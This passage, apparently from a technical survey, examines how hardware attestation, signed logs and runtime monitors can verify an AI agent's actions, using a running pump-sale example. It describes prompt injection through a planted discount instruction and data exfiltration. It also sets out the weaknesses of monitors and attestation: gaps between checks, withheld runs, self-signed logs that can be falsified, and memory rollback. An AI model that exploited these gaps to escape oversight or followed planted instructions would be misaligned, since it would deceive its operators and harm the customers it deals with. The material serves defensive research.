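| 1. Stock lookup, allowed | 230 | 36 | 00 01 36 | 39 |
| 2. Email to staff, blocked | 179 | 82 | 39 02 82 | 51 |
| 3. Send offer, allowed | 164 | 67 | 51 03 67 | 50 |

The hardware signs a quote that contains 50. The seller wants to hide the second event, so it deletes that row and renumbers the third as the second. The buyer's software replays the shortened record. The first event still gives 39, but the next step is now 39 02 67, which leaves 36. This doesn't match the 50 in the quote, so the software rejects the record. Swapping the last two events in the full record gives 27, which also fails.

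Without the quote, the chain would not be evidence that a run took place, because anyone can invent a run and compute a consistent chain for it. KNOX puts the chain's final value in the report data, along with the public key that signed the entries and a hash $s$ of the record's structure, which shows how the work branched if several agents shared it. One quote therefore covers the entire run.

A verifier checks this quote and the GPU's own attestation, replays the chain, and compares the hashes of the models' weights with those of the claimed models. It also confirms that every permitted call matches the plan, that every failed check led to a blocked action, and that no branch is missing.

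These measures protect the record of one run, but the company can still choose which records to hand over. Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require the share of blocked actions to stay below a threshold before allowing deployment. A company could lower that share by withholding the runs in which the monitor blocked the most actions. It could blame the missing runs on crashes, since KNOX discards a run's evidence if the machine crashes or the host kills the run. Regulators could probably prevent this by issuing a numbered nonce for each run and counting every unused number as a failure.

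### Tests with simulated tools

The tests drew on InjecAgent, a published collection of prompt injection attacks that describes 333 tools in 40 toolkits, such as Gmail, Amazon and Slack. Duddu and colleagues turned the descriptions into functions that return placeholder responses, so no test sent a real email or bought anything.

The evaluation used 400 generated cases, each marked "allow" or "block". The three exact rules (planned calls, system calls and stop conditions) had 200 cases of each kind, and the regulation rule had 75 of each. The executor was one of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B wrote the plans, and a separate copy of it judged compliance. The cases ran in 13 arrangements, from one agent with one task to six agents with six tasks.

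The exact rules made no errors in any arrangement, as expected, because comparing two hashes always reveals a mismatch. The result shows that the software works as designed.

The model judge was less reliable:

| Executor | Non-compliant disclosures blocked | Compliant disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

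These figures count only cases in which the executor actually sent the protected data, so a handful of cases could change a percentage noticeably. Still, nearly one in five non-compliant disclosures got through with Gemma, and the signed record would list each as compliant. The evidence shows which model gave the verdict and what information it had. Duddu and colleagues state clearly that the attestation doesn't prove the judge's accuracy, which has to be measured.

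Checking and recording added less than 1% to the running time in every test. With all four rules active, the overhead was 0.023% to 0.083% for a single agent and at most 0.419% for several agents in parallel. Each hardware quote took about 4 ms, while signing with a key kept inside the TEE took about 0.1 ms, which is why KNOX uses a hardware quote only once per run.

These percentages exclude the larger overheads of running the language models, including the planner and the judge, and of using a TEE at all. Planning alone took 4.6 seconds for a single task and up to 37.7 seconds for six, so a company whose agent doesn't already plan ahead would notice a delay. In earlier benchmarks, the TEE overhead was below 7%.

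### When a call depends on an earlier answer

Exact matching is easy when the planner knows every argument in advance, but often it can't know them. In the pump order, the planner can write "look up the stock" and "look up the price" before the agent has read anything. But the third call, "send an offer for 500 pumps at this price", needs a price that is unknown until the second call returns.

The planner could write "the price returned by step 2" in the planned call and have measured code fill in the number. This rule would stay exact, though it would no longer compare the call with a hash fixed in advance. Using this reference would be better than leaving the price out, because the rule then wouldn't detect a price lowered by a planted instruction. It would also be better than using yesterday's price, because the monitor would then block a legitimate offer whenever the price had changed.

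Free text is harder to handle. Duddu and colleagues describe an agent that collects product reviews, summarizes them and emails the summary. The planner can't write the summary before the agent has read the reviews. Their sample manifest fixes an email's recipient but omits its body. If the hash covers only the arguments listed there, a hijacked executor could still send the right person the wrong text.

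Fixed plans also handle unexpected events poorly. If the warehouse has only 300 pumps, a good salesperson would offer those and suggest a date for the rest. A fixed plan for 500 pumps has no such step, so the monitor would block the offer.

The tests could not measure how often this happens, because the tools returned placeholders that gave later calls little real information to depend on. The scoring also treated the plan as the correct answer, so blocking a harmless but unplanned call would count as a success. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block useful actions, but argue that this is tolerable in a sandbox, where regulators mainly want to know how often an agent departs from its plan. In commercial use, each blocked offer could be a lost sale. Exact plans therefore seem best suited to short, predictable tasks such as paying an approved invoice.

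### The filters that the quote does not show

The monitor tracks tool calls, but not what happens inside a tool. A compromised tool might open a network connection on its own. Duddu and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as an example of agents gaining unauthorized network access.

KNOX uses three Linux kernel features to limit what a tool can do. Seccomp blocks forbidden system calls, Landlock restricts which files a program can reach, and resource limits cap totals such as the number of running processes. The planner derives the settings from the tools in the plan, so a task that never uses the network gets no network access. In a 100-case test, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the forbidden actions, and the monitor and the kernel's filters together stopped all of them.

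The quote covers the kernel and the initial file system, which the machine measures at startup. KNOX creates these filters later, for each prompt, so the quote does not directly show that KNOX installed them. The signed manifest shows which filters KNOX was supposed to install. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose extending a runtime register with the filters actually applied, but leave that for future work.

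Elsewhere, the paper states that a verifier can confirm that the kernel enforced the network policy. That claim is too strong for the current design. A verifier could reach the same conclusion by checking that the measured code always installs the filters before any tool runs and stops if the installation fails. On Meta's machines, a startup check failed and the service started anyway, which shows why the second condition matters.

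### Logs that an agent signs for itself

KNOX's record is credible because measured code writes it and the executor cannot write to it. Most agents keep ordinary logs, and two drafts submitted to the IETF describe how to make such logs better evidence.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format so that auditors can read logs from different vendors' agents. A record contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, system events, and the model's written reasoning if available. The operator signs the record when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. The draft maps these fields to legal and industry requirements, such as the AI Act's rule that high-risk systems must record events automatically.

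One stated goal of the draft is to assure readers that a recorded conversation matches the one that took place. A signature alone cannot do this, as the draft's security section explains, because it reveals only changes made after signing. If the seller's agent emails the specification to the sales staff at 10:00, deletes that entry at 10:04 and signs the log at 10:05, the signature is still valid. The signer also supplies the timestamps, so the seller could date the whole conversation to another day.

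Birkholz and colleagues note that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format therefore has a field that names the recording program separately from the agent. An auditor can use this field to identify which program to examine, but the operator fills it in too. The written reasoning also calls for caution, because it may differ from the process that led to an action.

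Sokolov's draft on action evidence describes the same weakness as a "self-report limitation". The software that writes the log is the same software that might falsify it. A signature shows that somebody with the right key produced the record, but not which program used the key.

Sokolov proposes binding each record to evidence about the platform. A record contains hashes of the action, the authority for it (such as a customer's approval to pay up to a certain amount), the outcome and that evidence. It may also contain the hash of the previous record, linking the records in a chain. Sokolov warns that a chain alone doesn't stop an operator from cutting off the latest entries or showing different versions to different people. In the toy example, the first two events form a consistent chain that ends at 51, and only the quote containing 50 shows that a third event is missing.

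If the seller's log entry contains the hash of a genuine quote but the quote contains nothing about the entry, the seller could write a new entry with a different outcome and point it to the same quote. To prevent this, the hardware must also sign the outcome's hash, for example as part of the report data or a runtime register. Even then, the quote shows only that some program supplied the hash. The verifier still needs to know that this program was the measured recorder, and that the recorder received the real request at the point where it could take effect.

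Sokolov tested part of this with an emulated TPM and Veraison, an open-source verifier, by putting an outcome's hash in a register and submitting quotes over it. Veraison accepted the expected outcome and rejected both a different outcome and a quote with one altered byte. However, the part of Veraison that appraises TPM quotes never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had issued, so an old quote could have passed as new.

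The test also relied on a reference value computed in advance for that single record. A working agent writes new records all the time, so nobody could publish a reference value for each. Sokolov suggests that the verifier itself start from the approved state of the platform and add the record's hash, as the buyer's software does when it replays a runtime register.

### A faithful record of a false statement

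Suppose the seller adopts all of this. Measured code writes the log, the quote covers it, and the buyer's software checks the nonce. The agent looks up the stock, and the warehouse system reports 620 pumps when there are only 200. The recorder hashes "620", the stock check approves an offer of 500, and the agent sends it. The buyer can verify that the agent received the number 620 and applied the stock rule to it, but 300 of the 500 pumps offered don't exist.

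KNOX records the output of every tool in this way. Duddu and colleagues state that the hash of a tool's output does not show whether the content is correct, because tools are untrusted and injected instructions arrive in their outputs. The hash is meant to let a verifier see what the executor read and trace how it went wrong.

The same limit applies to outcomes. If an agent logs "payment sent", the entry is only the agent's claim until somebody compares it with an outside record. In Sokolov's payment example, the party relying on the log compares the log's hashes with the records it observed itself, and an auditor can check those hashes against the payment service's records. For the pump order, a signed stock statement from an independent warehouse would serve as the outside record.

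A faithful record is useful even when the content it records is false. If only 200 pumps arrive, the log can show whether the agent invented the figure of 620 or received it from the warehouse system. That could decide a dispute over the missing pumps.

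## Measuring again while the agent runs

The buyer trusts the seller's log because measured code wrote it, but the measurement may be weeks old. If someone has since altered that code in memory, the launch measurement will still match.

### A login program that accepted wrong passwords

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which something passes a check and then changes before anyone relies on it. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated the flaw on ordinary PCs with a TPM. These PCs hashed each program just before loading it and stored the result in the TPM's registers.

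The researchers wrote a small login program and let the PC load and measure it. They used a kernel module to change one byte of the running copy from 0x74 (jump if equal) to 0x75 (jump if not equal), so the program accepted any wrong password. The TPM's registers stayed the same because nothing had measured the program again. Unloading the module restored the original byte, so a later measurement would also have found nothing wrong.

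The same trick would work on the pump seller's price check. Reversing one comparison could make it pass unlisted prices and block listed ones.

The attacker needs some control over the page tables, which record where each program's memory is and whether the program may write to it. A TEE keeps the host out of this memory, so an attacker would need access from inside the TEE, such as through a bug in the agent's software or a policy that lets an administrator run commands in the container. An agent that constantly opens strangers' files gives attackers many chances to exploit such a bug.

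Bratus and colleagues proposed that the processor should interrupt any attempt to change measured memory and report it to the TPM. Sending the TPM a new hash after every change would keep its registers up to date but slow the machine down. They chose instead to have the TPM add a random value to a register after the first change, so that the register never again matches its reference value. They built a prototype using Xen, a program that runs virtual machines. The prototype detected all three of their attacks, which altered the page tables in different ways.

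The prototype checks for changes to code and other protected memory, so it misses attacks that don't change either. The researchers give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary text, and the program passes them to the database, which runs them. Prompt injection works in much the same way.

### Recording the time of the last change

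Measuring the program again every few minutes would reveal a lasting change, but an attacker could restore the original code just before each check. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, solve this for the tiny processors in devices such as electricity meters. Their design, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects writes to program memory. At every write, it stores the current time in a field that software can read but not change.

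The verifier sends a random challenge, $Chal$, and the device replies with the stored time $t_{LMT}$ and

$$H = \mathrm{HMAC}(\mathrm{KDF}(K, Chal),\ AR)$$

Here $AR$ is the whole program memory, including the time field. HMAC is a hash that requires a secret key, and KDF derives a one-time key from the challenge and the device's master key $K$, which only the attestation code can read. The verifier chooses a starting time $t_0$ and accepts the reply only if both of these hold:

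$$t_{LMT} < t_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H = \mathrm{HMAC}(\mathrm{KDF}(K, Chal),\ M)$$

$M$ is the expected content of program memory, with the reported time filled in. The second condition shows that the memory is correct now and that the reported time is genuine. The first shows that nothing has written to the memory since $t_0$. Together they prove that the device held the expected program from $t_0$ until the check.

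Suppose a power company queries a meter at 14:00 to check whether its software has been intact since 12:00. Someone installed false software at 13:00 and restored the original at 13:50. The program is correct again, so the second condition holds. But the software last changed at 13:50, after 12:00, so the company rejects the reply.

The circuit adds only about 1.4% to the processor's logic and registers. A second version needs no clock. It stores the challenge from the first authenticated request after a change, so the verifier can tell whether the memory has changed since an earlier successful check. This version adds 3.8% to the logic and 4.8% to the registers.

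Frequent measurement would be a much more expensive way to get the same result. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate that hashing 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second on a typical device. If the fastest malware needs a million cycles to install itself, do its work and disappear, the gaps between measurements must be shorter than that. The device would then have less than

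$$\frac{10^6}{10^6 + 3.6 \times 10^6} \approx 22\%$$

of its time left for its real job.

RATA doesn't carry over directly to an agent in the cloud. A customer who rents a server can't add a circuit to its processor. RATA's devices also run one program directly from a fixed area of memory, with no page tables. A cloud server loads programs and libraries as it needs them, so the time of the last write would nearly always be recent and would be weak evidence of tampering.

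Most importantly, RATA does not cover data memory. On these devices, only program memory can contain code that runs, so changing data cannot install new software. An agent's prompt, conversation and retrieved documents are all data, and changing them can change what the agent does. Extending RATA to data wouldn't help much, since the conversation changes with every message.

A runtime register can still provide something similar for items that rarely change. Suppose measured code adds an entry to the register whenever it loads a system prompt. If the seller switches to a dishonest prompt at 13:00 and back at 13:50, the register gains two entries that the seller cannot remove. A buyer who recorded the register's value at 12:00 will see a different value at 14:00, even though the agent is using the original prompt again.

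### Recording the program's path or its inputs

Some attacks misuse a program without changing its code, so a hash of the code would stay the same. For example, an overlong message might overwrite the address the program returns to after finishing a function, so that the program jumps to an instruction the attacker chose.

Control-flow attestation tries to detect this by recording the path the program takes. *EXIA*, a paper by Huang, Kao and colleagues from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes several designs. C-FLAT hashes each block of instructions as the program finishes it and compares the accumulated hash with a database of known paths. OAT records the outcome of each conditional branch, and the verifier then checks whether the code permits that sequence. Data-flow attestation instead records how data moves through the program and changes.

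Both methods have practical problems. Control-flow attestation often has to learn the correct paths from many runs, and more detailed records take more storage. *Run-Time Enclave Measurement in the Keystone Framework* (Ciravegna, Bravi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the number of possible paths can become unmanageable even for fairly small programs. Data-flow attestation usually requires special analysis tools or changes to the program, and its results are often hard for an outsider to verify.

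Both methods can detect an attack that sends the program or its data down an unexpected path. According to Huang and colleagues, neither can detect malicious input that leaves the expected paths unchanged.

EXIA therefore records the inputs themselves. On AMD machines, a component more privileged than the application and the operating system hashes each input before the application can read it, and adds the hash to a chain like the one in KNOX. The verifier computes a chain the same way from the inputs it expects, and a match shows that the application received exactly those inputs.

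The overhead was small in most of the tests, though it varied with the task:

| Task | Added running time |
|---|---|
| Training a small GPT-2 model | 0.47% |
| Training two image-recognition models | 0.44% to 5.89% |
| Running the same two models | 0.53% to 18.30% |
| Database commands | 0.29% to 1.38% |
| Signing messages and checking signatures | 2.13% to 2.14% |

These figures are for input attestation, not for control-flow or data-flow attestation. The larger percentages for the image models come from processing one image at a time, when there is little other work to mask the added time. Hashing took 1.51 ms per 4 KB on the AMD machine. At that rate, hashing a 100,000-token context, roughly 400 KB of English text, would take about 0.15 seconds.

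EXIA works only if the verifier knows every input. This is realistic when a model trains on a public dataset, or when the verifier is also the only user. The pump buyer knows its own messages but not the seller's product sheets, stock figures or notes about other customers. The seller could disclose some of these inputs, but not secrets such as its lowest acceptable price.

An expected input can also be harmful. EXIA guarantees that nobody has slipped in an unexpected input, and Huang and colleagues treat any fault that an expected input triggers as a reliability problem, not a security one. The chain will still match if the official product sheet contains a planted instruction.

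### A planted instruction on a valid path

Suppose a pump costs \$400, and a stranger has added the sentence "give everyone 20% off" to the product sheet. The harness retrieves the sheet, adds it to the context and calls the model. The model outputs a call to the "send offer" tool, and the harness sends an offer for \$320.

With a clean sheet, the harness would have called the same functions in the same order and sent an offer for \$400. A record of its path would look the same in both cases. Data would also take the same route, from the document store to the context, through the model and into the offer.

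Recording what happens inside the model would not help much. A language model does broadly the same series of multiplications and additions whatever text it is given. A sentence planted in that text changes the numbers, but nobody has a list of acceptable numbers to compare them with.

An instruction can also lead to a different but equally valid path. If the product sheet tells the agent to email the buyer's specification to the sales staff, the harness will call its email function. A clean sheet would have led to a different path, but the agent is allowed to send email, so any list of permitted paths would include this one. A verifier would need a rule about this particular email to reject it, such as KNOX's check against a plan.

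The price check in measured code would still block the \$320 offer, but not an instruction to say nothing about the faulty seal.

### What MITRE's runtime layer watches

MITRE's draft adds a runtime layer to its checks of the platform and the image. At regular intervals, monitoring software inside the TEE compares the running system with what its operator expects. Spina and colleagues also state where each kind of check can fail:

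| Evidence | Comparison | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel tables that direct system calls and interrupts | Hashes from startup | Hooks that redirect kernel functions without changing the tables |
| Kernel modules | A list of permitted modules | The same hooks, which need not change the module list |
| Programs and libraries loaded after startup | Known hashes | Scripts and code that the system generates or fetches while running |
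| New processes | A list of expected programs | An attacker who uses only expected programs |
| Outgoing network connections | A list of permitted destinations | Data hidden inside a permitted connection |
| System calls of each process | A learned profile | An attacker who stays within the profile |

The hooks in the first row are ordinary Linux features for tracing what the kernel is doing, but a sufficiently privileged attacker could use them to redirect execution. The draft recommends listing all active hooks for thorough coverage, and requires systems that don't to disclose the omission. More advanced tools can also check the structure of the kernel's memory, which would catch some attacks that the tables don't reveal.

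Scripts are a particular concern with agents because developers often write harnesses in Python, and some agents write and run new scripts as they work. A log of loaded files may not include these programs, so the draft recommends watching what they do.

This monitoring would catch some consequences of a planted instruction. If the agent follows the instruction and sends the buyer's specification to a stranger's server, the monitor would detect that the server isn't on the list of permitted destinations. But an email carrying the specification to the seller's own sales staff through the company's mail server would look normal, because the monitor checks where data goes and doesn't read its content.

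The layer also reserves a place for outside tools that detect gradual changes in a model's outputs. The draft doesn't yet define what evidence these tools should supply, so a seller could not use this part of the layer to show a buyer that its agent still answers as it did last month.

The monitoring software produces a verdict of PASS, ALERT or FAIL inside the TEE or in a protected part of the same hardware. It runs there partly because the kernel checks may cover gigabytes of memory and partly to keep the raw evidence private. The draft allows it to run as a container beside the agent or at a higher privilege level. The higher level is probably safer, because an attacker who controls the kernel could feed false information to a container that depends on it.

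An ALERT leaves the machine's access in place. Operators use it while they are still learning what behavior is normal, so a buyer should ask whether unusual connections cause an ALERT or a FAIL. After a FAIL, a key service can withdraw the keys that the agent needs to read data or use other systems. The draft recommends replacing the failed machine instead of repairing it, and starting the new one with a complete set of checks.

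### Thirty actions between checks

The default interval between checks is 60 seconds. If the seller's agent acts every two seconds, it takes

$$\frac{60}{2} = 30$$

actions between one check and the next. An attacker who alters the code just after a check could influence all 30. On average, if the alteration comes at a random moment, about 15 actions will follow before the next check. The agent also keeps acting while the monitor finishes its work and the verdict reaches whoever can stop it.

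The attacker might also block the reports. Spina and colleagues propose a dead man's switch, in which the reporting service declares a FAIL if a machine sends no evidence for too long. They recommend a limit of twice the interval, which allows for one lost report. At the default setting, the limit is 120 seconds, or 60 actions.

| Interval | Actions between checks | Actions before the silence limit |
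|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 30 | 60 |
| 10 seconds | 5 | 10 |
| 4 seconds | 2 | 4 |

Credentials can further extend the time an agent can act after its reports stop. The draft suggests giving an agent short-lived credentials that it can renew only while its status is PASS, with a lifetime of no more than two to three times the interval. If the agent renews a credential just before the 120-second limit, the longest recommended lifetime keeps that credential valid for another 180 seconds. Unless somebody revokes it, the agent could use it for up to 300 seconds after the last report, which is enough for 150 actions.

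A service that publishes verdicts must also state its interval, so that a buyer can set a stricter limit, such as no longer trusting the seller's agent after 70 seconds without a report. The occasional lost message would then interrupt a sale, but the agent could take at most 35 actions without a report.

Some of these actions are easier to undo than others. The two companies can cancel 30 offers that the agent sent at the wrong price, but they can't make the sales staff forget the buyer's specification once the agent has sent it to them, even if a FAIL verdict arrives 20 seconds later.

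The interval between checks also affects whether they catch temporary changes. If an attacker alters the kernel's tables for six seconds and then restores them, a check at a random moment within the minute has a 10% chance of catching the change. If the attacker knows when the check will run, the chance is zero. New processes and network connections are easier to catch because the monitor records them as they happen. Even a program that starts and finishes between two checks leaves an entry, unless the attacker has disabled the recorder.

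### Choosing when to check

Ciravegna and colleagues measured how long it takes to check a running program again. They modified Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors. When a verifier requests a check, a small security program pauses the operating system and the protected application, then hashes every page of the application's memory that the application isn't allowed to change.

For a small web server, the run-time measurement covered 122 of 243 pages and took 83 ms on an emulated machine, compared with 196 ms for Keystone's usual measurement at launch. On a physical test board, a complete cycle from the request to the verifier's decision took 2.75 seconds. The researchers suggest checking every one to three seconds on servers and every ten seconds on low-power sensors, but call these figures only indicative.

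The method saves time by skipping writable pages, whose hashes would differ from run to run. It therefore misses changes to an agent's conversation and retrieved documents, which the agent would keep in those pages. It also misses changes that an attacker reverses before the next check, a problem RATA solves on smaller devices.

A new quote cannot replace this kind of check. KNOX took about 4 ms to produce a quote and Jin and colleagues' system took 98 ms, but in both cases the hardware was signing values it already had, so an altered program could get such a quote just as quickly.

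The seller can check at fixed intervals, whenever somebody asks, or before particular actions. The table below applies the two Keystone times to 30 actions, which take a minute without checks. It assumes the agent waits for each check to finish and that two of the 30 actions are offers.

| When the check happens | Checks | Waiting at 83 ms each | Waiting at 2.75 s each | Actions that can follow a lasting change unnoticed |
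|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 seconds | 1 | 0.08 s | 2.75 s | Up to 30 |
| Before every action | 30 | 2.5 s | 82.5 s | None, if no change occurs between check and action |
| Before each offer | 2 | 0.17 s | 5.5 s | Any actions between offers, but not an offer |

Checking before every action would be tolerable at 83 ms per check but would more than double the running time at 2.75 seconds. A real server is much faster than the test board, but an agent has far more memory to hash than a small web server. Including the model's weights would make each check even slower, as PAL\*M's overhead for a single response showed.

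On-demand checks suit events that nobody can schedule. The draft's examples include a warning about a new attack, an investigation after an incident, and an auditor's request. An on-demand check collects the same evidence as a periodic one and applies the same rules. However, somebody has to know when to request it. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon also warn that malware may notice the incoming request and erase itself before the check begins. Periodic checks at unpredictable times are therefore still useful, even if the buyer can request a check on demand.

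A check before each consequential action seems to be the best trade-off for most agents, but the seller must decide which actions are consequential. Measured code should identify them from a fixed list. If the model classified them instead, a planted instruction could lead it to treat an offer as routine. The list should include any action that is hard to reverse, such as making a payment, signing an offer or sending confidential data outside the TEE.

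Something outside the altered program also has to enforce the check, because an attacker who controls the harness can skip it. A key service could hold the key that signs offers and use it only after a PASS. Or the buyer could refuse any offer that comes without fresh evidence. The evidence should include a hash of the offer and the buyer's nonce, so that the seller can't reuse a PASS from an earlier offer. An attacker could still alter the code between the check and the signature, but would have milliseconds to do it instead of a minute.

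Sending the specification is a consequential action for the buyer, so it should ask for a check just before sending it and another before accepting an offer. Between those checks, the specification stays in the seller's memory, perhaps for hours, so the seller also needs to be checked periodically. Two agents that want to do this today would have to agree on their own procedure. Spina and colleagues leave repeated mid-session attestation between agents to future work.

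## Handling memory and outside facts that change before use

An agent can act on outdated information even if nobody has touched its code. Suppose the pump seller's agent looks up the stock and finds 620 pumps available. The model takes ten seconds to write an offer for 500, and in that time another customer buys 300. The stock rule in the measured code compares the offer with the latest lookup and allows it because 500 is less than 620, though only 320 pumps remain. Measuring the program again would not detect the problem, because the code has not changed.

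This is the same TOCTOU flaw as in the altered login program, except that the change happens outside the TEE. The agent's saved memory has a similar weakness because the host storing it can return an older copy.

### Finding the flaw in agents' plans

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) presented the first study of this flaw in language-model agents, *Mind the Gap*. They started from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. They removed the tasks that test prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, since the flaw requires a check followed by a use. This left 66 tasks.

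AgentDojo supplies a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. The researchers searched these sequences for a call that reads something, such as a calendar, followed by a call that depends on it not having changed. They labeled 56 of the 66 tasks as potentially vulnerable, meaning that a badly timed change could mislead the agent. The label does not imply that anyone carried out an attack.

They then tried three defenses, using GPT-4o as the agent's model:

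| Defense | How it works | Effect alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewrites "check whether the file exists, then open it" as a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair | Detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the agent's own |
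| Fused tools | Software replaces a risky pair with a single tool that makes both calls | The average gap between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Lilienthal and Hong suggest that rewriting had little effect because the tasks were so explicit that the agent had few tools to choose from. The monitor missed most cases because it relied on the tools' descriptions and did not use the user's request or the agent's plan.

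With all three defenses, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The 12% looks strangely low given that 55 of 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable. It probably includes only the cases the monitor detected, since a 14% detection rate on 55 plans gives about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, the combined defenses removed about three detected cases, and neither percentage includes the many that the monitor missed.

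Fused tools had the clearest effect, but they still make two calls rather than one indivisible operation, so another customer can buy pumps in the remaining 0.07 seconds. The fused tool must also use the result of its first call, because the shorter gap achieves nothing if the tool rechecks the stock but sends the offer regardless.

### Web pages that change while the model thinks

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. The agent takes a snapshot of a page, and its model typically needs 5 to 15 seconds to choose the next action. The agent then clicks on the live page, which may have changed since the snapshot. In one test, the user wants a plane ticket for at most \$600. The page shows \$500 when the agent takes the snapshot and \$700 by the time it clicks.

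The study tested 10 open-source agents on 14 cases. Nine cases used specially built pages that changed on a fixed schedule, and five used real sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. All 10 agents failed every case in which data changed or a one-time code expired.

Seven agents also failed every case where the layout changed, for example when a pop-up covered a button. The other three passed them all because they select a button by its identity in the page's structure. Agents that click at screen coordinates hit whatever is there at the time.

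The proposed defense uses two standard browser features to record changes to the page while the model plans. Just before the click, ordinary code checks the record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this defense to one agent and ran each case 10 times. The defense blocked every failure and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A system-prompt warning about page changes had no measurable effect.

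A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final inspection and the click. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to be anything from $a$ to $b$ seconds, and the remaining gap lasts $w$ seconds. An attacker who makes one change at the best possible moment then succeeds with probability

$$p_{\max} = \frac{w}{b - a} = \frac{0.13}{15 - 10} = 2.6\%$$

for planning times between 10 and 15 seconds. Real planning times are less regular. In 1,000 trials with a change after 13 seconds, the attack succeeded twice, and in 1,000 with a change at a random time, it succeeded three times.

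The defense detects only changes that reach the page. If the airline raises the price on its server without updating the page, the defense records nothing. The defense can also cancel harmless actions, because many sites constantly refresh their advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer a conditional click, which would take effect only if the target still matched a description supplied by the agent.

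### Making an action depend on current facts

The warehouse could solve the pump seller's problem by accepting a request such as "reserve 500 pumps if at least 500 are free". Its database would check the stock and reserve the pumps in one operation, so no other sale could happen between the check and the reservation.

Another method uses version numbers. The agent reads the stock record and its version, say 17, and later asks the warehouse to reserve 500 pumps only if the record is still at version 17. A hash of the record would work the same way. Web servers can support such requests through the standard If-Match header, and many databases have an equivalent.

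*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of check on a PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as restarting a job or granting someone a role. In most trials, another program changed the data just before the agent's write. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an audit update, were harmless.

| Method | Unsafe writes, out of 3,520 attempts | Harmless changes that blocked a write, out of 1,600 | Median time |
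|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Recheck, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if stated conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

Rechecking did not help here because the test forced each change into the short gap between the recheck and the write. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of the rechecked writes were unsafe. Rechecking therefore protects well against changes that fall in the gap by chance, but less well against someone who can time a change precisely.

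Stated conditions gave the best results, but they cover only the hazards the developer thought of. The researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, such as another program using up a shared quota. The conditions caught none of them, and the version check caught three.

The harness, not the model, should supply the version number. When the models supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different version number from the one it had seen, and the wrong number sometimes matched the record's new version. When the harness recorded the version, no unsafe writes occurred.

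Permissions can change too. In one arrangement, the agent checked its authorization with a separate service and then wrote to the database. If somebody revoked the permission between the check and the write, the write still went through, which made 9.1% of all writes unsafe. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues recommend that the system applying the change also validate the authorization.

Locking the stock record while the model runs would also prevent changes, but it would hold up every other sale. *CoAgent* (Lyu and Zhang, 2026) points out that traditional locks are a poor fit because a single agent transaction can involve minutes of model computation.

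The seller can build some of these remedies into measured code, while others depend on the warehouse:

| Remedy | What measured code can enforce | What the outside service must do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy | Read a file once, check it, and use the same bytes afterwards | Nothing, but the copy may become outdated |
| Recheck just before acting | Repeat the lookup and cancel if the answer no longer permits the action | Nothing, but a short gap remains |
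| Require a version or hash | Record the version when reading and attach it to the request | Compare the version and apply the change in one operation |
| Combine check and use | Send only the combined request | Offer such a request and carry it out in one operation |

An attestation quote can assure the buyer that the agent always sends a conditional request, but not that the warehouse respects the condition. The buyer would need separate evidence for that, such as a signed reservation from the warehouse.

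Some actions, such as sending an email, have no conditional version. *Atomix* (2026) describes a layer between the agent and its tools that holds back irreversible actions until the whole transaction is ready to commit. Measured code could do the same, though the outside facts might still change just after the email is sent.

### Restoring an older memory

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so an agent that needs to remember anything must save it elsewhere, usually on the host's disk. Measured code can encrypt and sign the saved state so that the host can't read or change it. But the host can still carry out a rollback attack by supplying an older copy, which also has a valid signature.

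Suppose the pump buyer's company lets its agent spend \$1,000 on sample parts. The agent saves its state after each purchase:

| Saved copy | Total spent | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$100 | \$900 |
| 5 | \$900 | \$100 |

The host restarts the agent and gives it copy 1. The agent checks the signature, reads that it has spent \$100, and allows another \$900 of purchases. It has now spent \$1,800, although the code that enforces the limit worked correctly each time. If the host does this $n$ times, the total in dollars is

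$$900 + 900n$$

A new quote wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither the launch measurement nor the nonce shows how old the saved state is.

*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, uses the messaging app Signal as an example. Signal lets users recover their keys with a short PIN, and a program in a TEE limits the number of wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud provider could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again.

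The dishonest pump seller could also roll back the agent's notes to a point before it learned about the faulty seal. The agent might then deny the defect without any instruction to lie. A signed list of approved data sources would still match if it identified the memory store only by its address.

### Counters and ledgers

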